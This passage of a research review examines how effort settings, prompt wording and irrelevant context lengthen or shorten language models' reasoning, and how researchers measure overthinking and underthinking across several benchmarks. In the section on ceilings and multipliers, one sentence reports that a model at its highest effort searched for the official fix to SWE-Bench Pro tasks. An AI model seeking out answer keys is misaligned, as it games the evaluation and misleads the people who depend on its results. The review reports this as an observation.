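A second attempt at top effort helped much more than a second attempt at low effort, so the benefit isn't just from trying twice. Starting at top effort always solved more tasks than starting low, but it also cost more. With GPT-5.6-sol, it solved about three more tasks in every hundred for an extra $2.25 a task, or roughly $72 for each additional success. With GPT-5.6-luna, each additional success cost less than a dollar, so there is little reason to start low.

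These figures assume that the outside check is always right. Suppose low effort solves 60% of tasks and a retry would solve half of the rest, for a total of 80%. If the check wrongly accepts half of the failures, the total drops to 70%. An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for an outside check because these reports are often wrong. Laddering therefore suits code with good tests, but is hard to apply to an essay or a business forecast.

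### Where more effort helps

Results are more favourable on other benchmarks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York and gives agents its database of 235 tables and about 7.5 billion rows. The 210 tasks include banning fraudulent accounts, forecasting costs and dividing a budget for couriers' bonuses. Because the researchers control the simulation, they can score an action by its consequences. The table gives average scores out of 100.

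| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Each task again had only one run per setting, but the GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every step, and the overall gains are far too large to be due to chance. Gemini, Qwen and Muse gained little or nothing beyond medium. Part of the reason may be that some runs ran out of context or turns, and more effort can't help after that. All 65 runs that filled the model's available context were Qwen's, and 43 of the 56 that reached the 500-turn limit were Muse's.

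In one task, agents succeeded only at extra-high effort. They had to work out which customers were members when a company sent them a discount offer. The contract dates gave a plausible but wrong answer, because members with a declined payment lose their benefits after seven days while the contract still looks valid. Only three of 47 runs published the right table, those of Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at extra-high effort, and the same models failed at every lower setting. In its successful run, GPT-6.1 Sol started with the contract dates, then checked them against orders that had actually received a benefit. Because the check used a separate record and not just the model's earlier reasoning, it exposed 1,057 mismatches, and the model started again.

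These results don't contradict those from Terminal-Bench. Tomitsuka and colleagues report averages, which can rise even when a model fails some tasks it solved at lower effort. Their tasks also left more room for improvement, since even the best model scored about 33 at low effort.

Higher effort can still lower a model's average score. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows models a series of images from inside a physical apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with hanging pendulums. The model has to infer what someone outside did to the apparatus at each of six steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. On 200 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

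Gemini's drop from 31 correct answers to 16 is larger than chance would usually produce. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may bring in more details from the images without the model reading them correctly, so that later steps build on mistakes, but they did not test this. The results for single types of apparatus are weaker evidence because each type had only ten questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's rise from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums comes from six questions, and its fall from 70% to 50% on an optical device comes from two.

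### A ceiling, a multiplier or a price

Raising the effort setting might raise a limit on response length, so that only responses that would have hit the old limit grow longer. It might instead multiply the length of every response by the same factor. Or it might reduce the penalty for each token, as in DeepSeek's training, so that responses grow most where further reasoning is most useful.

The formula for the best length under a token price uses L, which measures how slowly reasoning pays off. With the same values as before, the best length at low effort is 680 tokens for an easy task with L = 200 and 2,197 tokens for a harder one with L = 2,000. Raising the effort enough increases the harder task's best length to 6,197 tokens.

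| Account of the setting | Easy task | Harder task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low effort, for comparison | 680 | 2,197 |
| Ceiling raised to 6,197 tokens | 680 | 6,197 |
| Everything multiplied by 2.82 | 1,919 | 6,197 |
| Price per token cut by 86% | 1,080 | 6,197 |

The accounts differ only in what they predict for easy tasks, so the tasks solved at every setting are especially useful for comparing them. If the setting were only a ceiling, a model that finished comfortably at low effort would cost about the same at xhigh, but costs rose several-fold. This is evidence against a ceiling for the agents in that study, although Google describes a maximum depth and some results for OpenAI's gpt-oss models do resemble one.

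Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier. Their figures show that higher effort multiplies costs, but not that the factor is fixed. From low to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5's cost on always-solved tasks rose 3.0-fold on Terminal-Bench and 5.2-fold on DeepSWE. For GPT-5.6-sol, the factors were 2.5 and 4.2. A penalty on each token could produce such differences, since its effect depends on the task. But cost is an imprecise measure of thinking, because the model also rereads more text in longer runs. A fair test would compare reasoning tokens on easy and hard tasks that need only one response.

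What the settings change probably also varies between models. Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget, which should produce something like a ceiling, while Inkling's penalised every token.

Treating the effort setting as a penalty per token fits the agent results best, but this account, like the other two, describes only the amount of work. At xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol thought for longer and also searched for the official fix. In terms of the expected value of control, the setting changed the identity of the control signal as well as its intensity. Raising the setting to get the same work done more carefully may therefore change the kind of work the model does.

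## How wording and surrounding text shift the amount of thinking

Claude's effort setting reaches the model as text in the prompt, and the rest of the prompt can also change how long a model thinks. Users sometimes do this on purpose by asking for careful thought or a quick answer. But an earlier conversation or a pasted document can have the same effect, even if it is unrelated to the question.

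### Asking for more or less thinking

Anthropic suggests wording that developers can put in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a whole conversation. To reduce thinking, the suggested text limits it to problems where it will clearly improve the answer and ends "When in doubt, respond directly." To encourage thinking, the suggested text is "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding." Anthropic also suggests adding a line to a single message. For example, an agent's software might ask the model to think hard when planning and to answer routine confirmations directly.

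Anthropic warns that results can depend on the exact wording and advises developers to test each phrase on their own tasks. When Claude thinks too much, the company recommends lowering the effort setting first, because only the setting is calibrated. Phrases have an advantage in long conversations, because adding one to the newest message lets Anthropic's servers reuse their stored processing of the earlier text. Changing the effort setting prevents this reuse.

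Some prompts lengthen responses a lot. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a prompt asked four models to consider ethical scenarios in detail and from many angles. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, wrote 2.33 times as much as when told simply to think step by step. The language of the prompt may also matter. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 visibly reasoned more often when prompted in English, while another model did so more often in Korean. Some of the runs compared also differed in whether the request explicitly turned thinking on, so language may not be the cause.

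### Telling a model to hurry

Telling people to hurry mainly lowers their decision threshold. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also respond to urgency. They asked six models 2,017 questions and requested step-by-step reasoning. In the urgent version, they added a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The table shows the average change across all six models and the results for QwQ-32B.

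| Questions | Average change in tokens | QwQ-32B tokens | QwQ-32B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | −10.6% | 793 to 695 | 96.2% to 96.6% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | −8.4% | 759 to 655 | 96.2% to 96.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | −5.5% | 6,847 to 6,332 | 59.5% to 62.4% |

The savings were small, and accuracy didn't suffer. On GPQA it rose for all six models, by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points, though some of that may be chance. The models saved a smaller percentage of tokens on harder questions, which Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest was deliberate, but five of the six cut more tokens per question on GPQA than on the easier OpenBookQA. The urgent sentences could also ask directly for a quick answer, so the models may have been following a request for brevity without judging how much time was available.

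A second experiment, BombRush, gave the models a countdown. A model moves through a grid of 64 squares to find a hidden bomb, guided by signals about the bomb's distance and direction, and every 100 tokens of reasoning use up one second. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as time ran out. Their reasoning stayed about the same length in a version with no time limit, so getting closer to the bomb doesn't explain the change. This resembles a threshold that falls as a deadline approaches. But Qwen2.5-72B, which was brief from the start, hardly changed, and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 cut its reasoning sharply after the first step even without a deadline, though it cut more with one.

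Time pressure has less consistent effects on models' judgements. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule, such as whether wearing brand-new shoes breaks a no-shoes rule meant to keep the floor clean. Some models ignored instructions about time pressure, and the human pattern appeared most clearly in smaller models. The researchers argue that ignoring such an instruction can be reasonable, because a deadline reduces a person's thinking time but not a model's. They didn't measure the length of reasoning, so their results don't show whether the models thought less.

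### Stakes, threats and requests to double-check

Under the decision model, more serious errors justify more thinking, but researchers have hardly tested whether language models respond this way. A good experiment would change only how serious a mistake would be and count the reasoning tokens.

The closest controlled tests involve tips and threats. In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried both on 198 GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions. According to Ukranews' *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*, the promised tips ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion, and neither tips nor threats affected performance. Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin's Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy* reports that some prompts improved results on individual questions by up to 36%. But the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions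 would benefit, and with nearly 300 questions, a few large gains could easily arise by chance. The tests are weak evidence of how models respond to stakes, because they measured accuracy and not the amount of thinking, and because a tip for the model doesn't make an error worse for the user.

Asking a model to double-check its work produces more checking, but those checks may accomplish nothing. *DoubtLess* (2026) prompted a small model to double-check every step. In an example about finding divisors, its output introduced one check after another, including a second check of the divisors of 56. The method uses the small model as an example of excessive checking and makes a larger model less likely to start such checks once it has an answer.

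More specific instructions seem to work better. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared three follow-up instructions on 2,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B had already attempted. The first told the model to continue, the second to criticise and repair its answer, and the third to make at least two specific checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem. The third instruction gave the highest accuracy and the best balance between wrong answers corrected and right answers spoiled. It also told the model to keep its answer if every check passed, so the model probably spoiled fewer right answers.

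### Reasoning about questions with no settled answer

An instruction to think longer can also change what kind of answer a model gives. Bogdan (2026) argues in *Free Energy Heuristics* that a reasoner that doesn't know how far to trust its own evidence should stop after a few of the most reliable clues. Further reasoning should therefore make answers to deeply uncertain questions worse. Bogdan preregistered this hypothesis and the standard for confirming it before collecting the data.

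Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, with five attempts each, giving 7,875 responses. Thirty-one questions had no settled answer. They included long-range forecasts, questions about invented things and strategic choices against unknown opponents. The correct response to these was "cannot be determined", which was always one of the options. The other 14 were arithmetic or probability questions with definite answers.

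When models answered directly, they chose "cannot be determined" on 77.1% of attempts at the uncertain questions. This fell to 66.5% when they had to reason in three steps or fewer, 64.7% with about seven steps, 64.4% with about 15, and 62.1% with no set length. On average, instructed reasoning lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points. Adjusted for differences between models and questions, the estimated drop was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Accuracy on the definite questions fell by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

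The result met the preregistered standard, but not every model followed the pattern:

- All three Qwen2.5 models showed it clearly.
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned the same way, but neither result was conclusive on its own.
- The result for Mistral 7B was inconclusive.
- Phi-3.5, the smallest model, showed the opposite pattern. Its accuracy on the definite questions fell by more than 20 points when it had to reason, which may explain part of the reversal, because the analysis compares the two groups of questions.

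None of the seven was a specialised reasoning model. In a planned check that let the effect of reasoning vary from question to question, the probability that the overall effect was in the predicted direction fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% that the main analysis required.

Most of the drop came with the first few steps, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of reasoning at all than about the effect of reasoning for longer. It also can't fully separate worse judgement from a greater willingness to commit to an answer. A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would score 100% on the uncertain questions, and the definite questions apparently didn't offer that option. One sample forecast in the benchmark is whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. A model that answers "no" after reasoning may be making a sensible forecast, but it would get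 no credit. The safest conclusion is that instructions to reason made several models more willing to answer questions they would otherwise have left open.

When Bogdan compared responses by the number of steps the models wrote, instead of by the instruction, the result reversed, and more reasoning seemed to help on the uncertain questions. The number of steps a model writes depends partly on how the attempt is going, so this comparison is as misleading as the one between fast and slow answers in people.

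### How irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found much larger changes in reasoning length without any instruction about length. They gave five models each problem alone, together with a second unrelated problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and as the second turn of a conversation that began with a different problem. The table shows average reasoning tokens and accuracy on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

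| Model | Alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 20,165 (62.4%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 17,404 (67.0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 5,635 (52.8%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 7,530 (71.0%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8%) | 17,408 (64.0%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 19,831 (69.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 (82.8%) | 13,653 (67.0%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 21,693 (82.5%) |
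| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 19,630 (65.0%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) |

(With a second problem, the token count is the average per problem.)

Reasoning became shorter in every case but one. Kimi K2's reasoning did not get shorter when it followed an earlier problem. Qwen3.5-27B used 43% fewer tokens after the Shakespeare text and solved about 27 fewer of the 400 problems.

Shorter reasoning didn't always lower accuracy much. The largest cut was 74%, from an average of 12,927 tokens to 3,334, when Gemini 3 Flash answered GPQA questions after an earlier turn. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so most of the missing reasoning had apparently been unnecessary. When the same questions followed text from Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank by 66% and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Rodionov and colleagues also ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each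 and found that accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

Even a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on the easier MATH-500 problems, and longer text cut it by about half. When the irrelevant text was mathematical lemmas and proofs, the model used 15,465 tokens on the olympiad problems and scored 68.0%, almost the same as with Shakespeare.

Training for long reasoning may create this sensitivity. The researchers compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of training. The ordinary version, which answers without long reasoning, wrote slightly more when irrelevant text came first. All three reasoning versions wrote less, including one trained only to imitate examples of reasoning.

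### Why the models stop sooner

The models used almost as many tokens as before to reach a first candidate answer, but far fewer after reaching it. The table shows the average token count for each stage on MATH-500.

| Model | Before first answer, alone | Before first answer, after Shakespeare | After first answer, alone | After first answer, after Shakespeare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 2,624 | 1,677 |
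| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,115 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,273 | 589 |

Much of the lost reasoning was therefore self-checking. The plays didn't seem to confuse the models. Qwen3-32B occasionally mentioned *Coriolanus*, dismissed it as irrelevant and went on with the problem.

Researchers used resampling to test directly how irrelevant text affects when a model stops reasoning. They took nearly finished reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written after irrelevant text, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones, varying only the amount of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it and 46% with about 16,000. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "but" fell from 46% to 20%.

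The irrelevant text must have changed the model's rule for stopping. The model was continuing the same argument each time, so a better argument can't explain the difference. But the jump from 21% to 46% probably exaggerates the change, because the reasoning came from runs that had ended at that point with irrelevant text present, so it was likely to end there again under the same conditions.

A fairer test starts from reasoning that a model wrote with the problem alone. The researchers did this with two other models:

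| What comes before the problem | Qwen3.5-27B stops | Gemma 4 31B stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.0% |
| Long irrelevant text | 14.8% | 35.5% |
| Earlier conversation | 18.8% | 56.8% |
| Four earlier exchanges | 28.8% | 60.7% |

Earlier conversation clearly made both models more likely to stop. Long irrelevant text had little effect on stopping in this test, especially for Gemma, although it shortened Gemma's full responses by about a third. A changed stopping rule is therefore a well-supported explanation for the effect of earlier turns, but a less certain one for the effect of long text.

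In the decision model, a person stops sooner if they have a lower threshold or overestimate the evidence. To test for overestimation, the researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B near the end of its reasoning and asked how confident it was. When shown the same reasoning, which had been written with the problem alone, the model gave the highest rating 62% of the time with no irrelevant text and 90% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so its answers mostly shifted from "highly likely" to "almost certain". This still suggests that irrelevant text makes the model more confident in the same reasoning, and its threshold may not have changed.

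### Whether more checking restores accuracy

If the missing checks caused the errors, making the model check again should reduce them. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning the model had written after the Shakespeare text. They then let the model continue, with the plays either kept in the prompt or removed.

| Model | After Shakespeare | Extra check, text kept | Extra check, text removed | Problem alone from the start |
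| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Gemma recovered most of its lost accuracy, but only when the irrelevant text was gone. Qwen recovered less than a quarter of its loss even then. One percentage point is only four problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Retraining gave a similar result. Rodionov and colleagues trained a reasoning version of Olmo 3 on examples with irrelevant text added. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of such text cut the model's reasoning on MATH-500 from 2,671 tokens to 1,908 and lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points. Afterwards, the added text barely shortened the reasoning, from 2,869 tokens to 2,806, but accuracy still fell by 2.3 points. Shorter reasoning therefore explains only part of the errors that irrelevant text causes. The text also seems to make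 each token of reasoning less useful, like a lower drift rate.

Putting Shakespeare's text before an olympiad problem is an artificial test, and the researchers didn't study agents whose prompts fill up with old tool results. They also didn't identify what changes inside the models.

### Obeying an instruction and judging a task

A model can follow instructions about length without being good at judging how much thinking a task needs. Prompts differ in how much of that judgment they leave to the model. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called TALE that searches for the best token budget for each problem and states it in the prompt, so the model only has to follow it. Another method limits each reasoning step to about five words but leaves the number of steps to the model.

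The survey also cites evidence that each task has a minimum number of tokens a model needs to solve it. Suppose one problem needs 300 tokens and another needs 3,000. A model that stays within a 1,000-token limit will fail the harder problem and may still use more than 300 tokens on the easier one.

To measure judgement, researchers have to keep the wording fixed and change the task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) did this with a content moderation task in which people and six reasoning models compared pairs of posts containing slurs. The choice was harder when both posts contained the same slur. On those pairs, people took about 31% longer, and the models used 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens without being told to think longer.

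*Reasoning Shift* tested judgement by keeping the problem the same and changing the text around it. A model that judged only what the problem needed would have thought for about as long each time. Rodionov and colleagues also tried a prompt that demanded "absolute maximum" effort with no shortcuts. This prompt lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about 14% both with and without the Shakespeare text, so the text still cut the reasoning by 51%, as it had under the ordinary prompt. Gemma's reasoning got 15% longer in both cases, while Qwen3.5-27B's did not get longer in either.

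The instruction and the irrelevant text therefore acted almost independently. For gpt-oss-120b, asking for maximum effort after the Shakespeare text added about 1,600 reasoning tokens per problem, while removing the text added about 12,300. If long conversations have a similar effect, starting a new chat for a hard question may produce more thinking than asking the model to think harder.

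## Measuring overthinking and underthinking

A change to the prompt, the setting or the surrounding text can make a model think longer or stop sooner. Judging whether the change was an improvement requires a measure of overthinking and underthinking. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same response.

### What different researchers count

The oldest measure looks at tokens after the first correct answer. Chen and colleagues, who ran the 2+3 test, define

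outcome efficiency = average of (tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens)

and enter a zero for any response that never contains a correct answer. On MATH500, this gives 52.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 51.0% for DeepSeek-R1, so about half of their tokens came too late to matter. The zeros make comparisons between models misleading, though. Llama 3.3 70B writes one solution per problem and stops, so its efficiency is the same as its accuracy, 75.4%. It looks more efficient than QwQ, which solved 93% of the same problems.

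A second approach is to look for tokens that don't improve accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* compares the same model with thinking on and off. If the model already gets a question right with thinking off, all the extra text counts as overthinking. The paper also proposes a finer definition, in which overthinking begins when one more stage of reasoning improves accuracy by less than a chosen amount. On a set of date calculations, Qwen3-235B would have scored 63% if it had stopped after eight stages, but scored 53% with its full reasoning.

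On the same paper's date calculation tasks, thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 8.7% to 45.4% at the hardest of five difficulty levels, the largest gain at any level. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that thinking helps only on tasks of medium difficulty.

Other researchers count the right answers that a model reaches and later abandons. By this measure, overthinking causes errors as well as wasting tokens. To measure underthinking, Wang, Liu and colleagues, who traced the ellipse problem, searched wrong responses for promising lines of reasoning that the model had dropped.

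### One response under four measures

Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2, by 5 or by both. The answer is 60. A model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens:

| Tokens | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 300 | Adds 50 and 20, subtracts the 10 numbers it counted twice, and gets 60 |
| 301 to 700 | Repeats the calculation and gets 60 again |
| 701 to 1,000 | Starts counting the numbers divisible by neither, which would confirm 60, but drops this halfway |
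| 1,001 to 2,000 | Decides that numbers divisible by both don't count, and gets 50 |

The next table compares this response with one that is identical except that the last line goes back to 60.

| Measure | Ends with 50 | Ends with 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens after the first correct answer | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Tokens without a gain, if the model is right with thinking off | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens without a gain, if it is wrong with thinking off | Not counted | Not counted |
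| Right answer abandoned | Yes | No |
| Promising line dropped | Yes, at token 1,000 | Not counted, because the response is correct |

The first measure, Chen and colleagues' formula, would give both responses an efficiency of 15%, because it requires only that a correct answer appear somewhere in the response. The second measure depends on a separate run with thinking off. The last two depend on the final line, the only difference between the responses.

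The measures also suggest different remedies. Counting tokens after the first correct answer favors stopping at token 300, while looking for abandoned lines of reasoning favors continuing past token 1,000 to finish the count. Either would have led to 60, but at token 300 the model had no answer key to check that answer against.

### Right answers that models abandon

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate wasteful overthinking, which they call "verbose", from harmful overthinking. In both, the model reaches the right answer and continues. The overthinking is wasteful if the model still ends with that answer and harmful if it ends with a wrong one. To find where the model first reaches the right answer, they cut each response at its line breaks and made the model answer immediately from each partial version. The harmful rate is the share of all questions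 on which some partial version gave the right answer but the full response did not.

| Model and questions | Accuracy with full reasoning | Harmful rate | Accuracy at the best cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, 2025 AIME | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, 2025 AIME | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding, so it isn't separate evidence of how much stopping at the right point would help.

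Lucky guesses inflate the harmful rate, as they inflated the earlier hindsight measures. If a model guesses at random on questions with four options and switches once to a different option, its first guess has a 25% chance of being right, so its harmful rate on those questions will be 25%. If it goes through three different options, the rate is 50%, because it has dropped two of the four.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main cause of harmful overthinking. In their tests with images, it was more common on open-answer questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. Their argument is strongest for the AIME, because its answers are whole numbers up to 999 and a blind guess almost never succeeds. But the open-answer and multiple-choice tests used different questions. A model can also narrow an open-answer question to two or three candidates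 and then pick the wrong one.

Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, classified the errors in 4,842 harmful responses to image questions. Most errors were faulty logic or misreadings of the image, and calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. In one response, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase.

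The paper also reports that stopping early didn't reduce harmful overthinking. In one version, the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% while accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. These figures are hard to interpret because the sum of the two rates rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, which shouldn't happen, since cutting a response short can't add right answers to it.

### OptimalThinkingBench

A test that penalises only overthinking would favour a model that never thinks. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore built OptimalThinkingBench in two halves, one that measures overthinking and one that measures underthinking.

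The easy half has 133 easy mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 fields. Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those it then answered correctly in all eight attempts. The hard half has 60 competition mathematics problems and 550 puzzles of 11 kinds, such as finding the shortest path through a maze. The researchers kept a kind of puzzle only if the small Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the far larger Qwen3-235B without thinking by more than ten percentage points.

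On the easy half, the score starts from accuracy under a token limit t:

accuracy under t = share of answers that are correct and used fewer than t thinking tokens

The thinking-adjusted score is the average of this over all limits from 0 to 1,000 tokens. That works out to a simple rule. A correct answer with T thinking tokens earns 1 − T/1,000 points, and a correct answer with 1,000 or more earns nothing. On the hard half, the score is plain accuracy. The final score combines the two:

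final score = 2 × easy score × hard score / (easy score + hard score)

This combination is closer to the lower of the two scores, so a model has to do well on both halves. The table shows some results from the October 2025 version of the paper, which covers 33 models.

| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
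| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

o3 had the highest final score of the 33 models. Thinking roughly tripled Qwen3-235B's accuracy on the hard half, but its final score fell because it used an average of 1,632 thinking tokens on the easy questions, 98.3% of which it answered correctly.

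That result depends heavily on the 1,000-token limit, which in effect subtracts a thousandth of a correct answer for each thinking token. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, this suits a user who would pay 4 cents for a correct answer. Someone who would pay more should put less weight on token counts on the easy half.

The benchmark's score on the hard half doesn't depend on how many tokens a model uses, so the benchmark measures overthinking only on easy questions. On the hard half, Claude Sonnet 4 used about 14,000 tokens per question and gpt-oss-120b about 5,000, with almost the same accuracy.

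The final score can also rise when accuracy on hard questions falls sharply. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained with L1, a method for controlling the length of reasoning. Its thinking on easy questions fell from 1,588 tokens to 867, but its accuracy on the hard half fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. The final score still rose from 24.3 to 28.5 because the starting score on the easy half was very low.

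One of the paper's smaller experiments gives clearer evidence of misplaced effort. When the researchers added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, the models' thinking grew by about 42 tokens per option, even though the questions had not become harder.

### Why long responses are often wrong

The most common mistake in this research is trying to detect overthinking by plotting accuracy against response length. Long responses may be wrong more often simply because the problems are harder, as with slow answers in people.

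In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 150 MATH-500 problems three times each. They sorted each model's 450 responses by length into ten groups of 45. The table shows seven of the groups for two of the models.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1, words | DeepSeek-R1, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
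| Shortest | 141 | 80% | 483 | 93% |
| Second | 192 | 91% | 652 | 100% |
| Fourth | 322 | 93% | 1,674 | 78% |
| Sixth | 534 | 84% | 2,412 | 76% |
| Eighth | 1,359 | 80% | 3,887 | 76% |
| Ninth | 2,580 | 62% | 4,961 | 69% |
| Longest | 4,525 | 44% | 8,898 | 84% |

R1's accuracy drops sharply in its longest responses. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen3's accuracy "essentially flat", although it falls from 100% to 69% as responses get longer, then recovers to 84%. The recovery is a difference of seven correct responses and could be chance, but the fall is a difference of 14, so chance is a less likely explanation. Zhai and colleagues suggest that R1 writes long responses when it has difficulty with a problem, while Qwen3 writes them habitually.

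A length limit may explain part of the contrast. Zhai and colleagues state a limit of 8,192 tokens. R1's longest responses averaged 4,525 words, which could come close to that limit if the text is full of formulas, so some probably broke off before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest responses averaged 8,898 words, so the stated limit can't have applied to that model. R1 was right in only about 80% of these runs, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 96.4% on the full MATH500 set.

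Even without this problem, the table couldn't show that long reasoning caused R1's errors. A fairer comparison keeps difficulty roughly constant. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) split AIME and GPQA questions into an easier and a harder half, and used only questions that had both short and long responses.

| Model | Easier, short | Easier, long | Harder, short | Harder, long |
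| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

On the harder questions, Qwen3-32B was right twice as often in its long responses as in its short ones, a pattern that a single graph of accuracy against length would have hidden. R1 still did worse when it wrote more. But two levels of difficulty are a coarse control, because some questions in each half are harder than others. A response can also become long because that attempt is going badly.

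### What truncation and random assignment add

Truncation removes differences in difficulty by comparing each response with shorter versions of itself. Zhai and colleagues did this for correct responses. They divided each one into N steps and found the smallest number of steps, k, after which the model could give the right answer if forced to stop. They define

redundancy = 1 − k/N

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of mathematics problems. When GPT-4o mini answered from the same partial reasoning instead, the range was 31% to 60%. Measured redundancy therefore depends on which model gives the answer.

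The count starts at one step, so if a model could have solved a problem without thinking, nearly all of its response counts as redundant rather than all of it, even if the first step contributed nothing. Zhai and colleagues also left out responses that ended in a wrong answer, so the measure can't detect right answers that the model abandoned.

Truncating a model's reasoning can only test the effect of less thinking than the model chose to do. To test more, a researcher has to set the amount, for example by randomly assigning each question to a low or high effort setting. Hard questions are then equally likely to end up in either group, so a difference in accuracy too large for chance must come from the setting. Running every question several times at both settings is better, because both groups then contain the same questions. Both designs measure the effect of the setting as a whole, which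 may change the model's method as well as add tokens.

### When effort falls on the hardest puzzles

Puzzles let researchers increase difficulty in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

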